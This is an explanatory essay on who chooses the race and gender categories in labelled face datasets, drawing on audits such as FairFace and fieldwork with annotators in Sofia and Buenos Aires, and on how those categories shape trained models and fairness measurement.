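# Who sets race and gender categories in labelled datasets, and how those categories enter trained models

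## Who decides how people are labelled in a dataset?

Many machine learning systems learn from labelled datasets, which are collections of photographs, texts or recordings with a category attached to each item by a person. When the items are pictures of people, the categories often include race and gender, and whoever commissions the labels usually decides which races and genders are on the list. In 2019 a small annotation company in Sofia, Bulgaria, labelled faces for a local computer vision company, which sent its instructions by email. The email gave two options for sex, male and female, and seven for ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The ethnicity list has no obvious entry for a Samoan, and the nearest match for a Nigerian is "Afroamerican". *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reproduces the list from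 fieldwork at the annotation company.

The company that sent the email is the requester, which many writers call the "client". A requester is a company, laboratory or researcher that commissions annotations and writes the instructions. Annotators look at the pictures and pick the labels. They are one kind of data worker, a term for anyone who earns money by collecting, labelling or checking data for machine learning. The label set is the fixed list from which an annotator must choose.

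### From a product to a ground truth

A label set usually starts with a product. If a retailer wants software that counts the men and women entering a shop, the developer needs pictures labelled "man" and "woman", and the order doesn't require any other category. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) interviewed an engineer at a German computer vision company who described a similar process. The engineer called the firm's customer "the king" and said that engineers translate the customer's business requirement into a requirement for labels. The categories can therefore originate with the requester's customer, who never sees the data.

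The requester next writes instructions. Miceli and Posada collected 210 such documents from an outsourcing company in Argentina and three online platforms operating in Venezuela. The core of each document is a set of categories, usually with definitions, examples and counterexamples. One task asked workers to select only one of six answers for the race of the person in an image: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous. "Ambiguous" was for pictures in which the worker could not identify the race at all, so a worker who recognised someone as both White and Asian had no accurate answer. In another task, the worker looked at a box drawn on an image and chose male, female or other. "Other" meant that the box contained no face, so a worker who thought the person was neither male nor female could not record that.

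Workers typically pick from a drop-down menu of the labels the requester allows, and most of the interfaces that Miceli and Posada describe do not let them add others. Some general-purpose tools let the project's owner, generally the requester or a manager at the outsourcing company, allow workers to add labels.

Other people then check the annotators' work. At the Buenos Aires company where Miceli, Schuessler and Yang also did fieldwork, a reviewer explained that annotators bring hard cases to the reviewer, who asks the team leader if necessary. The team leader asks the quality assurance analysts, who ask the contact person at the requester's company. The requester has the final say. People in the industry told Miceli and colleagues, in different words, that quality means doing what the client expects. The German engineer similarly defined "noise", the usual word for errors in data, as whatever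 doesn't fit the guidelines. Reviewers can catch careless annotation this way, but not a bad category, because the category is part of the standard they check against.

Requesters often have several annotators label the same item and then combine the answers. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, describe majority voting as a common way to reduce many judgements to one released label. If two annotators choose "Asian" for a face and one chooses "Indian", the dataset records only "Asian". Annotators can vote only for categories already on the list, so the vote doesn't change which categories are available. Dataset developers also choose whether to discard the minority labels. For *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for measuring fairness in computer vision, the developers gathered labels from three annotators and released all of them.

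This process produces the ground truth, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. In the standard account, given in TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), training compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and adjusts the model according to the difference. Developers train classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories, in this way. Moore and Toumpanakis, in *Ground truth*, an entry in a radiology reference work, define the term more carefully as data "assumed to be correct". In radiology, they note, that assumption sometimes rests on pathology or laboratory results and sometimes on the opinion of experienced radiologists. A biopsy can show that every radiologist who looked at a scan was mistaken, but no laboratory test can check the label "Caucasian". Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*,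 call ground truth in general a construct of human consensus, one that often reflects the views of a particular group of experts and developers, who pass their definitions down to annotators. That seems too strong for labels that a biopsy can check, but it is about right for race and gender labels on photographs, although annotators join the consensus only after the developers have fixed its terms.

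### Platforms and outsourcing companies

Requesters find annotators in two main ways. A crowdsourcing platform splits a job into small tasks and distributes them online to people working from home. An outsourcing company has its own workforce and managers and takes on the job as a project. Miceli and Posada studied both between 2019 and 2021. (Their Argentine company appears to be the one from the 2020 study, to judge by the interviewees' code names, so the two papers overlap as evidence.)

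At the Argentine company, a manager received the requester's instructions, put together a team, and held a briefing so that everyone would, in the words of one analyst, "think in the same way". Workers could ask questions, and hard cases could go to the requester, but Miceli and Posada found that workers' concerns about a task rarely reached the requester. Requesters pay considerably more per item than they would on a platform, but many prefer this arrangement because they expect better data from a specialised company with managers they can talk to.

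Algorithms do most of the supervising on the platforms. The instruction document is usually all the training a worker gets, and the worker cannot send comments to the requester. Several of the documents include a warning that people who give low-quality answers will lose access to the task and their pay for it. One platform, which Miceli and Posada call Tasksource, falls between the two routes because it employs coaches and puts new workers through week-long unpaid courses that it calls "boot camps". The two routes also overlap in how they pay. The platforms pay by the task and the Argentine company paid a regular wage, but the Sofia company, though an outsourcing company, relied on about 60 freelancers and paid them by the picture.

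Requesters sometimes share control over the instructions. The Argentine company's managers and team leaders drafted them together with its most important client, a large e-commerce corporation. Another client left the workers to invent the labels, though these were for vehicles in road footage.

### Authority, knowledge and payment

A person has epistemic authority when others accept their judgement of what is true or correct, whether or not the person deserves it. Miceli and colleagues use the term to describe what they saw at both companies they visited. The higher a person's position, the more readily annotators accepted that person's view of which label was right, and the requester ranked highest. Denton and colleagues also write that workers see requesters as better informed and try to judge from the requester's standpoint, but they take this point from the 2020 fieldwork and add no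 new evidence for it.

A requester can have this standing and also know better than the annotator on some questions, because the requester knows what the product is for. Whether a police car should count as a car in a self-driving dataset depends on what the software has to do when it detects one, so the requester is the right person to ask. Whether the man in a photograph is Korean is a different sort of question, because the requester may know nothing about him. Annotators can easily make the mistake of deferring to the requester on this question too, since both questions reach them in the same document and through the same menu.

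A contract normally lets whoever pays for the work specify it, and an annotator can follow the specification while thinking it foolish. Miceli and colleagues found that even when annotators or managers felt that a classification went against their own values, they held that "the one who is paying" has the right to impose meaning. A person can believe this without supposing that the payer knows anything about race. Denton and colleagues point out that requesters on crowdsourcing platforms keep full rights over the data they receive even when they reject the work and withhold pay. They cite a 2015 survey by Janine Berg in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it.

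An annotator may pick "Latino" because they trust the requester's list of categories or only because they want to be paid. The label is the same either way, so researchers can't learn the reason from the finished dataset. They have to interview and observe annotators, which makes fieldwork important to this subject.

### What a photograph can show

Researchers use "race" to mean several different things. Roth, in *The multiple dimensions of race*, distinguishes racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race (the race a person believes others see them as), phenotype and ancestry. Roth treats these as correlated but distinct, and argues that scholars who use one word for all of them end up comparing different variables. For labelled photographs, the important distinction is between observed race, which an onlooker assigns from a person's appearance, and self-identification,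 which the person reports. The same distinction applies to gender. Survey researchers can collect both kinds of data about the same person, and Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, keep self-identified race and interviewer-observed race as separate measures.

An annotator working from a photograph can judge only how a person looks to others. The photograph shows skin under a certain light, hair, and perhaps clothes and a room, but not how the person would describe themselves if asked. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial categories in computer vision, accordingly treats the race labels in such datasets as observed race, which annotators ascribe to people based on physical characteristics. Some requesters make this explicit, as in the instructions for *FACET*, which refer to "perceived" skin tone, but the Sofia email said only "ethnicity".

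It matters whether a dataset claims to record how people identify or how they look to others, because the two kinds of label fail differently. An annotator's guess about how someone identifies can be wrong, and asking that person would settle it. A label for how someone looks to others depends on which annotators the requester hired. If three annotators agree that a woman is White, their agreement shows that they see her alike, but not what she would call herself. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the term "conceptual overfitting" for the general habit of ignoring such gaps, in which developers, for convenience, force a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. A dataset that presents onlookers' impressions as people's race or gender fits that description well.

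Requesters could ask the people in the pictures, and tasks occasionally come close to this. One of the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied had workers upload photographs of themselves or their relatives and enter details such as age and gender. Workers who described a self-portrait were identifying themselves, so the information came from their own statements, not the photograph. Even when people identify themselves, someone still decides which options they can choose from. *The Social Construction of Visualizations* (2025) notes that the US census has people identify their own sex but restricts them to male and female.

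### Official classification before machine learning

States were sorting people into fixed lists of races long before anyone trained a model on the results, and apartheid South Africa was unusually thorough about it. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification systems and their consequences, describes how the Population Registration Act of 1950 required a racial classification for every person, under four main headings: European, Asiatic, coloured (the official term for people of mixed race) and native. The director of the census decided each case, starting from the 1951 census returns. The classification determined where people could live and work, and marriage or sex across its lines was a crime. Yet the legislators had no scientific definition of race. Officials went by "appearance and general acceptance and repute", and in practice some of them tested hair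 with combs and pencils. People who objected had thirty days to appeal to a board, then waited fourteen months on average for an outcome. About 100,000 applied for reclassification, and the few who succeeded were moved to another heading, while the headings themselves stayed the same. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, received a white identity card after his neighbours swore affidavits that they accepted him as white. The government responded by amending the Act. It could classify people without knowing any more about race than Wong's neighbours did. Once such a classification becomes part of everyday administration, people tend to take the categories for granted and stop seeing the political decision in them, a process Bowker and Star call naturalisation.

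## Where do requesters get their race and gender categories?

South Africa's four headings were in a statute, so anyone could look them up and see who had enacted them. The label sets of face databases are much harder to trace. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases to learn which race and gender categories the developers had used, where those categories came from, and how faces were assigned to them. Most of the developers hadn't explained their choices. Academic developers like these are requesters too, because they choose the label set, although some also do the labelling themselves.

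### An audit of 92 face databases

Scheuerman and colleagues wanted databases that researchers were using, so they began with research papers. They collected 18,661 papers from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and 4,000 from that of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, two of the largest associations in computing. Removing duplicates left 16,505. Of these, 781 listed face recognition or face classification as a keyword, and 277 of those were from 2014 to 2019. The researchers read these 277 for any mention of a database and found 160 databases, with contents ranging from photographs to electrocardiograms. They kept the image databases, excluded those without people in them and two for which they could find no documentation, and merged most of the different versions of the same database, which left 92.

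The procedure favours public databases that academics cite. A company like the one that emailed the annotators in Sofia has no reason to publish its label set, so the audit can't show how typical that email was. The keywords also favour face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Recognition software can work without race or gender labels, and the developers of many of the 92 databases didn't supply any.

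Thirty-four of the databases had no information about race or gender. The developers of another 25 gave totals for the whole collection, such as the percentage of women, without labelling each picture. The other 33 had labels on individual images, which a developer can use directly to train a race or gender classifier. All 33 had gender labels, and 15 also had race labels.

Scheuerman and colleagues then checked whether the developers had described how they labelled the images. For race, the developers of six of the 15 databases had done so, and three of those six had also given a source for their categories. For gender, four of 33 had described the process and two of 33 had given a source. These numbers are low even though the criteria were lenient. Some explanation of the process was enough to count as a description, and a source could be a citation or the developers' own claim to expertise,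 as long as it justified the definitions.

The gender count may be slightly too low. Scheuerman and colleagues name four databases with a description of how gender was labelled, but they also quote the developers of a fifth, 10k US Adult Faces, who explained that twelve online workers had judged each photograph for gender, race and age. Including it would make the count five out of 33, which would hardly change the overall result.

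Many of the developers recorded the lighting, image quality and camera angles at length, but they seem to have regarded race and gender as facts about the picture that needed no such record. Where a source did exist, it sometimes left the origin of the labels unexplained. VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs, took ethnicity from Freebase, an online database of general facts, so a reader who wants to know how an actor was assigned an ethnicity would have to ask whoever compiled Freebase.

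### Many lists of races, one list of genders

Developers disagree widely about what the races are. The Radboud Faces Database, from a Dutch university, has two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". People of Moroccan descent are one of the larger minorities in the Netherlands, so this list probably describes who was available to photograph. It would make little sense as a list of races anywhere else. PubFig, a collection of pictures of public figures, uses White, Asian, Black and Indian, although an Indian face also fits the Asian category.

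MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers published in 2016 and the company later withdrew, had no race labels on individual pictures. But its developers described the collection in terms of "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" people, which they considered "all the major races in the world". The last two terms come from the racial science that earlier scientists used to rank peoples, and Scheuerman and colleagues found them in no other database. The developers also wrote that the dataset's large scale guaranteed its diversity, although it sampled only celebrities.

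MORPH is more informative, because its developers described how they handled conflicting race labels. They had taken their photographs from public records, in which 33 people had different races recorded for different pictures. For some of these people, the developers chose the race that appeared on at least half of the person's pictures. For others, they looked at the pictures and settled on a race if the team broadly agreed. The team found the race of the remaining people, including people of mixed race, difficult to guess, and labelled all their pictures "Other". The conflicting records were evidence of how these 33 people looked to different observers, but the cleaned labels gave each person a single race, so a researcher who downloaded them would see no sign of the disagreement.

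There was almost no such variety for gender. Nearly all developers used two categories, though some wrote "gender" and others "sex", often for the same thing, and some used "man" and "woman" instead of "male" and "female". One database marked its files with an M or a W, and another used family roles such as son and daughter. The developers of the Real-World Affective Faces Database reported that 5% of their faces were "unsure", which records the annotators' doubt rather than a third gender. PubFig had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for "female" or "attractive man". Presumably a face without the "male" label counted as a woman's.

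The documentation gives little evidence that developers agreed on gender categories because they had thought about them and reached the same answer. Only two teams justified their gender categories, and both described the split into male and female as a limitation. One was the IBM team behind Diversity in Faces. The other was Buolamwini and Gebru, who built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from photographs of members of parliament to test commercial gender classifiers. They used two sexes because the systems and benchmarks they were evaluating used two. This is a sound reason, since a classifier can't be scored on an answer it can't give. Developers who doubt a category may therefore have to adopt it to examine products that already use it.

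### How FairFace arrived at seven races

Dataset makers rarely record how they chose their list of races. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) is an exception. Kärkkäinen and Joo built a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, because White faces dominated the existing public datasets and models trained on those datasets worked less well for people of other races. They wanted roughly equal numbers of each race, so they first had to define the racial categories.

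Kärkkäinen and Joo started from what they call a commonly accepted classification from the US Census Bureau, with six groups: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. The census itself, however, asked about Hispanic origin in a separate question from race. Kärkkäinen and Joo knew that many people treat Latino as an ethnicity. They define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, and they mention that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. They still counted Latino as a race, "which can be judged from the facial appearance". They offer no evidence that it can, and their example of the Asian immigrant seems to count against it.

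Next they separated out Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, saying that these groups "look clearly distinct". Elsewhere they concede that Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern faces resemble East Asian and White ones, and argue that leaving such large groups out of a dataset is a strong form of discrimination. The second argument is better, because if a product fails for Southeast Asians, it matters that someone can find out, whether or not an onlooker can reliably tell a Thai face from a Chinese one. But the labelling depended on onlookers making such distinctions reliably.

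They then removed the categories for Native Americans and for Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they had found very few pictures of either group. That left White, Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern. A Samoan has no category on this list or on the one in the Sofia email. Here, that is because a collection of Flickr photographs had too few Pacific Islanders, which has nothing to do with whether Pacific Islanders are a race.

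To balance the racial groups, Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled an initial random sample of 7,125 faces, used it to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures, and adjusted how many pictures they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe.

The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Three workers judged each face, and an answer became the ground truth if at least two of them gave it. If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the picture to three more workers, and discarded it if those didn't agree either. Suppose a woman looks Latino to one worker, White to the second and Middle Eastern to the third, and the next three workers split the same way. The dataset is supposed to record workers' impressions, but it excludes her because those impressions differ. The rule therefore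 makes the seven races look more separate in the dataset than they were on Flickr.

Kärkkäinen and Joo considered the voted labels still too noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it over the same pictures, and manually rechecked every face where the model's label differed from the workers'. This can find slips, such as a worker clicking the wrong button, without a manual recheck of every face. It can't find a mistake that most workers made consistently, because the model would have learned to repeat it. It also doesn't test the categories, since the model was limited to the same seven.

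The finished dataset does allow a test of one of them. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on it and tested the model on other photographs: pictures posted by Twitter users in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, photographs from news outlets, and pictures of protests. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these as well. On average, the model matched the workers' labels for 92.8% of the faces they had labelled White, 81.5% of those they had labelled Black and 24.7% of those they had labelled Latino. Guessing at random among seven races would match about 14%.

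Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained versions of the model on about 9,000 and 18,000 of their images. Accuracy was higher with the full dataset than with 9,000 images for each of the other six races, but for Latino it fell from 28.1% to 24.7%. Differences between Flickr pictures and news pictures may explain some of the low accuracy. Still, if people could judge Latino from the face in the way the paper assumes, more examples ought to have helped. More likely, annotators choose this label using something other than a stable set of facial features, and two groups of annotators don't use it in the same way.

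### Why requesters choose the lists they do

The simplest reason requesters use race and gender categories is that their product needs them. The audit shows that this holds for academic work as well as commercial orders. Labels on individual images were common in databases meant for classification, while developers of recognition databases often gave only totals. But the product's purpose rarely determines exactly which races to list. An advertiser who wants to know the "ethnicity" of passers-by could be satisfied with four groups or with seven.

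Many researchers take whatever categories are already in their data. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers on race and fairness presented between 2018 and 2020 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the leading conference on the subject. Fairness researchers try to find and correct discrimination by algorithms, so they should be more alert than most to how racial categories are chosen. Twenty-four of the papers used specific racial categories, with 14 different schemes among them, and only nine of the 24 gave any reason for the choice.

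When they did give reasons, availability was a common one. Rodolfa and colleagues combined race and ethnicity in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them that way. The office had set up its records for its own administration, and the fairness study used those categories. Dwork and colleagues had no data on race or any other sensitive attribute, so they used the first two-valued variable in the dataset as a stand-in. That is defensible when demonstrating a mathematical method, but it shows how little the method depends on what the groups are.

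Technical convenience encourages short lists of categories. Some of the algorithms that Friedler and colleagues compared could handle only two groups, so they coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Other researchers merged small groups to get more reliable statistics. Abdu and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 papers divided people into Black and White or close equivalents, and they suspect that technical limits were often the reason, even in papers that didn't mention them. They also point out that the division between Black and White people has mattered a great deal to discrimination in the United States, which could plausibly explain the same choices, alone or alongside technical limits.

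Requesters also need to compare their results with earlier ones. To compare FairFace with UTKFace, an older dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo had to reduce their seven races to the four that both datasets could share: White, Black, Asian and Indian. A developer who expects to run such comparisons has a reason to copy the older list from the start. A choice can also gain authority as later researchers cite it. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race, and justified their scale by its origins in dermatology. Yang and colleagues (2020) later used skin colour too, but justified it as similar to prior work, so a reader has to consult that work to find the original argument.

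Researchers seem to take from the law the idea that race is an attribute to check, but they decide for themselves which races to list. Of the 60 papers, 27 described race in terms of legal protection, usually under American anti-discrimination law, and earlier critics had complained that the field borrowed its idea of race from the law. But none of the 24 papers with specific categories used the exact list from the US census. FairFace's developers also started from the census list and changed it in several ways before they labelled any pictures. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object that researchers often adopt racial categories with little attention to their history or to whether they suit the assessment at hand. The freedom that Abdu and colleagues document strengthens this objection, because researchers who aren't bound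 to an official list are responsible for the one they use.

Time and money matter at every stage. FairFace needed at least 325,503 judgements, three for each of its 108,501 faces, not counting those for pictures its developers discarded. Crowdworkers can supply judgements quickly. PubFig's developers gathered more than 125,000 confirmed labels in about a month. For FairFace, finding the Flickr users and asking how each person in their photographs identifies would have taken far longer, and many would never have replied. Extra categories also cost money, because each one needs enough pictures to train on and gives annotators another way to disagree. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) analysed a sample of 114 publications on computer vision datasets and found that the datasets' makers valued efficiency, among other things.

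The makers also valued universality and impartiality, which comes closer to explaining why so few of them defend their categories. Someone who believes that any competent person can see a face's race has no reason to explain how the labelling worked or who did it. Yet observed race depends on the observer, and workers in Manila may not mean the same thing by "Latino" as workers in Los Angeles.

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton conclude that dataset makers valued impartiality over positionality, the way a person's social position and experience shape what they see and how they classify it. Positionality applies to the people who write label sets as much as to annotators, and Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, examine how tech workers shape identity concepts in computer vision. Requesters still expect impartiality. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data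 Workers Shape Datasets*, write that requesters often treat data workers as computational and expect them to label quickly and objectively. Scheuerman is the first author of all these studies and of the 2020 audit, so they represent one research programme with a settled point of view and shouldn't count as independent confirmations of one another. A separate team, Abdu and colleagues, reached a similar result about missing justifications.

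A missing justification doesn't show that developers thought the categories were obvious. Conference papers have page limits, and a developer may have thought hard about the label set and then cut the explanation. Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that interviews might give a different picture of how researchers think about race. Some of what developers did write is better evidence. Developers of one facial expression database wrote that they had included "most ethnicities and races", which makes sense only if there is a known list of them. The claim about "all the major races in the world" in MS-Celeb-1M also implies such a list. So some developers do hold this belief, but it is unknown how many of those who gave no justification share it.

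There is little sign that developers have begun to explain their choice of categories. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little attention to justifying the choice of racial categories, and even less to how those categories shift with the context of a dataset or model. Abdu and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about their own field, noting that the conference they studied had become more self-critical after 2020. Their sample and the 92-database audit both end around then, so neither can show whether developers acted on the criticism.

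### What a fixed list is good for

Requesters have a strong argument for using race and gender categories, because nobody can measure a disparity between groups without saying who is in each group. In the FairFace paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a gender classifier on LFWA+, an older dataset of newspaper photographs in which most faces are White. On photographs from outside that dataset, it correctly classified 97.4% of Black men but only 43.2% of Black women, which is worse than chance. The same type of model trained on the FairFace dataset correctly classified 95.8% and 91.7%. Kärkkäinen and Joo needed gender labels to score the classifiers, and race labels to find a failure that an average would have hidden.

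The same need arises outside computer vision. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* points out that many techniques for making algorithms fairer require data on protected categories, which is often unavailable. *Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, reports that some researchers and advocates want companies without such data to infer people's race so that they can look for discrimination. Others object that the inferences are inaccurate, that the categories themselves are questionable, and that the data may encourage small technical adjustments where a system needs more radical change.

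For some of these purposes, an onlooker's label is the right one. If a shop's camera fails on people with a certain appearance, or a security guard follows them around, how they look matters, and their own description of themselves may be irrelevant. A requester studying such treatment is right to label observed race, provided the labels are described that way in the dataset.

But this argument supports having a fixed list and doesn't show that any particular list is a good one. Comparability also requires different requesters to use the same list, which they largely do for gender but not for race. Abdu and colleagues found nine different lists even among the eight papers that used more than two racial categories, because some authors used several lists. Two studies that both report accuracy for "non-White" people may therefore cover quite different populations.

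A short list of categories can also hide the disparity that someone is looking for. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their race classifier on outside photographs, it correctly classified 88.3% of Asian faces if East and Southeast Asian counted as one group. With the groups separated, the figures were 76.4% for East Asian faces and 37.6% for Southeast Asian ones. Someone with the shorter list would conclude that the classifier handles Asian faces nearly as well as White ones. Abdu and colleagues warn that a company could abuse this flexibility by choosing the grouping that makes its product appear fair. They don't report a case of this, but the FairFace figures show that the choice of grouping can make a large enough difference to give a company a reason to do it.

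The choice of categories is least visible for people with parents of different races. Only three of the 24 papers with specific categories disclosed how multiracial people were handled. One put them all in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other", and one left them out of the analysis. For the other 21 papers, researchers must also have done something with any multiracial people in their data, or inherited a decision from whoever collected it, but readers can't tell which.

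A single worldwide list would make studies comparable, but it would fit many places badly. "Moroccan" is a useful category for studying how software treats people in the Netherlands but nearly useless in Brazil. Abdu and colleagues therefore accept that different lists can be appropriate in different studies, and want every researcher to explain why the chosen list is relevant to the setting. Scheuerman and colleagues similarly doubt that a shared standard is possible or even desirable. Borradaile and colleagues (2020), one of the few teams in the sample to explain their choice, wrote two sentences calling their categories a simplified reflection of divisions in the United States and acknowledging that other ways of classifying people were possible.

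## Why do annotators accept the requester's categories?

Borradaile and colleagues told readers that other lists of races were possible. The email to the annotators in Sofia included no such note, and apparently none of them asked why it listed those seven ethnicities. Miceli and colleagues did fieldwork there and in Buenos Aires to learn how annotators make sense of images and who decides which classification is right. Earlier researchers had mostly looked to annotators' prejudices to explain biased labels, which assumes that annotators have considerable control over the labels.

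### Two companies in 2019

The fieldwork took place in Buenos Aires in June 2019 and in Sofia in July. Both companies practised "impact sourcing", meaning they deliberately hired people from poor or vulnerable groups and sold their work at competitive prices. About 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods, worked at the Buenos Aires office for $1.70 an hour, Argentina's legal minimum. The Sofia company hired refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Three salaried employees ran ten projects there with a pool of freelancers.

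A researcher watched annotators at work in both places and sometimes joined in. The team also conducted 24 interviews with people at the two companies, managers of larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff of a computer vision company in Berlin. They analysed the material using constructivist grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from what they observe and accept that their own interpretation shapes it. They tagged the material with 28 codes, including one for clients imposing their view and another for a team reaching agreement among themselves. They then grouped the codes into seven categories and combined several of those into a central theme, "imposition of meaning".

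The method suits a question about how something happens, because interviewees can bring up causes the researchers hadn't thought of. It can't show how often annotators defer, and a different team might have put more emphasis on the agreement among colleagues. The choice of companies also made a finding about power more likely. Miceli and colleagues say they wanted clear hierarchies so they could trace decisions to real people, and that they expected power tensions to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. Impact-sourcing companies were also the most willing to give the researchers access.

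Language was probably a bigger problem. In Buenos Aires the interviewer and the workers were native Spanish speakers. The Sofia interviews were in English, which most of the annotators spoke at a low or intermediate level, and colleagues translated for two of them. The founder had proposed the interviewees. An annotator who told the researcher that the work was easy may have had doubts but lacked the English to explain them, or may not have wanted to voice them through a colleague.

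### Labelling faces in Sofia

The pictures in the face project looked like photos from someone's phone: selfies, a family, a couple, a child holding a cat. The company's founder, whom Miceli and colleagues call Eva, said the pictures were for a face recognition model for mobile phones. Eva didn't know where they came from or whether the people in them knew about this use.

The short instructions required annotators to draw a box around each face and label it with a sex, an age group and one of the seven ethnicities, which included Caucasian and Afroamerican. The age groups were baby (up to 2), boy or girl (2 to 16), man or woman (16 to 65) and old man or old woman (over 65). Annotators then added five keywords of their choice to each image.

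Three annotators did the work and Eva checked it. One of the three, Ali, also managed the project. The researcher repeatedly asked how anyone could assign such labels from a photograph, and Ali seemed surprised by the question. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said, explaining that all the information was in the email. He remembered the adult age group as starting at 15, though the email said 16. When the researcher admitted having trouble telling whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around someone's eyes and said that everything was clear. He said none of the annotators had come to him with a question. The annotator who chose the keywords found most of them "pretty obvious".

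Ali's explanation was about age. Miceli and colleagues report that the annotators found race and sex just as straightforward, but they don't quote anyone explaining how to tell a Korean face from a Japanese one. It would help to know what annotators did when a face seemed to fit two entries on the list, or none.

About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no Middle Eastern category. Miceli and colleagues report both facts without connecting them. Most of the workers would have had no accurate label for a photograph of themselves or their parents. The client's pictures may have included few Middle Eastern faces, or the annotators may have noticed the gap and either chosen "Caucasian" without thinking more about it or decided that it was none of their business. In any case, these workers are unlikely to have thought the list covered everyone. When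 they called the task easy, they may have meant only that the instructions were easy to follow.

Eva had thought about the problem more than Ali had. Eva said that when the company was unsure about a label, it asked the client, and "we usually obey everything that they say", because the client's interpretation usually makes sense. Eva also called this project one of the company's most "controversial" and thought that somebody should raise moral questions about such work, but expected that clients wouldn't spend time or money on them. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients would rather have an outsourcing company "that doesn't ask too many questions". Anna also said that the nuances of race and gender were hard to explain across languages, and had never heard any of the refugees ask about them. So the annotators' silence and Eva's obedience had different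 causes, since Eva, the founder, could see what was wrong with the task and had a commercial reason to accept it.

### Counting vehicles in Buenos Aires

One job at the Buenos Aires company came close to testing what annotators do without a list of categories. To choose an annotation company, a large local corporation gave several the same trial job of counting and classifying the vehicles driving into a petrol station. It supplied no categories, so the annotators had to invent a set that was logical and didn't overlap.

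One annotation team was quite capable of building its own label set. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality assurance analyst started by trying to count everything in an hour of video. Some of them lost track within minutes, and the team leader suggested settling the categories first so that each annotator could count one kind of vehicle. They quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they worked, the annotators proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the analyst approved.

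The team then became unsure whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said that they weren't used to this kind of ambiguity. Nati, the analyst, explained how they dealt with it: "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Miceli and Posada describe what is probably the same project, and add that the requester wanted the labels in "neutral" Spanish, without Argentine idioms, so workers and managers had to debate which words for vehicles the client would consider neutral.

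Miceli and colleagues conclude that the requester's authority persisted even without instructions, because the team asked what the client would want instead of what was in the data. That describes the team accurately, but it is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. The company was bidding for a contract, and bidders try to guess what the buyer wants even when they don't respect the buyer's judgment. Guessing was also sensible, since the right way to count vehicles depends on what the count is for. A better test would have been a team that was free to choose ethnic categories for a client that had already signed.

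Elisabeth's memory of an earlier project is more telling because it shows a change of belief as well as behaviour. The client's instructions were clear, and Elisabeth was entirely sure of having understood the images correctly until the client sent corrections. Elisabeth then concluded "I had been wrong all along", not that the client had wanted something else. Miceli and colleagues don't say what the images showed, so the client may well have been right.

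### What makes it hard to object

The most obvious pressure on annotators is that they need the pay. A project manager at the Buenos Aires company told Miceli and Posada that it preferred not to hire candidates who could find work elsewhere. Venezuelan platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, at a time when Miceli and Posada put the national minimum wage at around $1 a month. One of these workers, who had diabetes and bought her own insulin, said she couldn't risk losing her only income. The platforms pay out only after a worker has earned a minimum of $5 to $12, so a worker who loses access before then also loses the money already earned. A worker who disputed a racial category could lose income they depended on and would gain nothing by it.

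Workers in richer countries face such pressure too. AWU-CWA, a trade union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, interviewed 15, and found that poor working conditions were widespread. Workers can also feel pressure without being threatened. *Cleaning up data work* (2024) draws on a researcher's 19 months inside a San Francisco startup, whose contractors in the Philippines spoke of their American managers as benevolent patrons and of themselves as grateful clients, partly to keep the managers feeling responsible for them. People who depend on a patron's goodwill have a reason not to criticise the patron's categories, although the study is about the relationship, not the labels.

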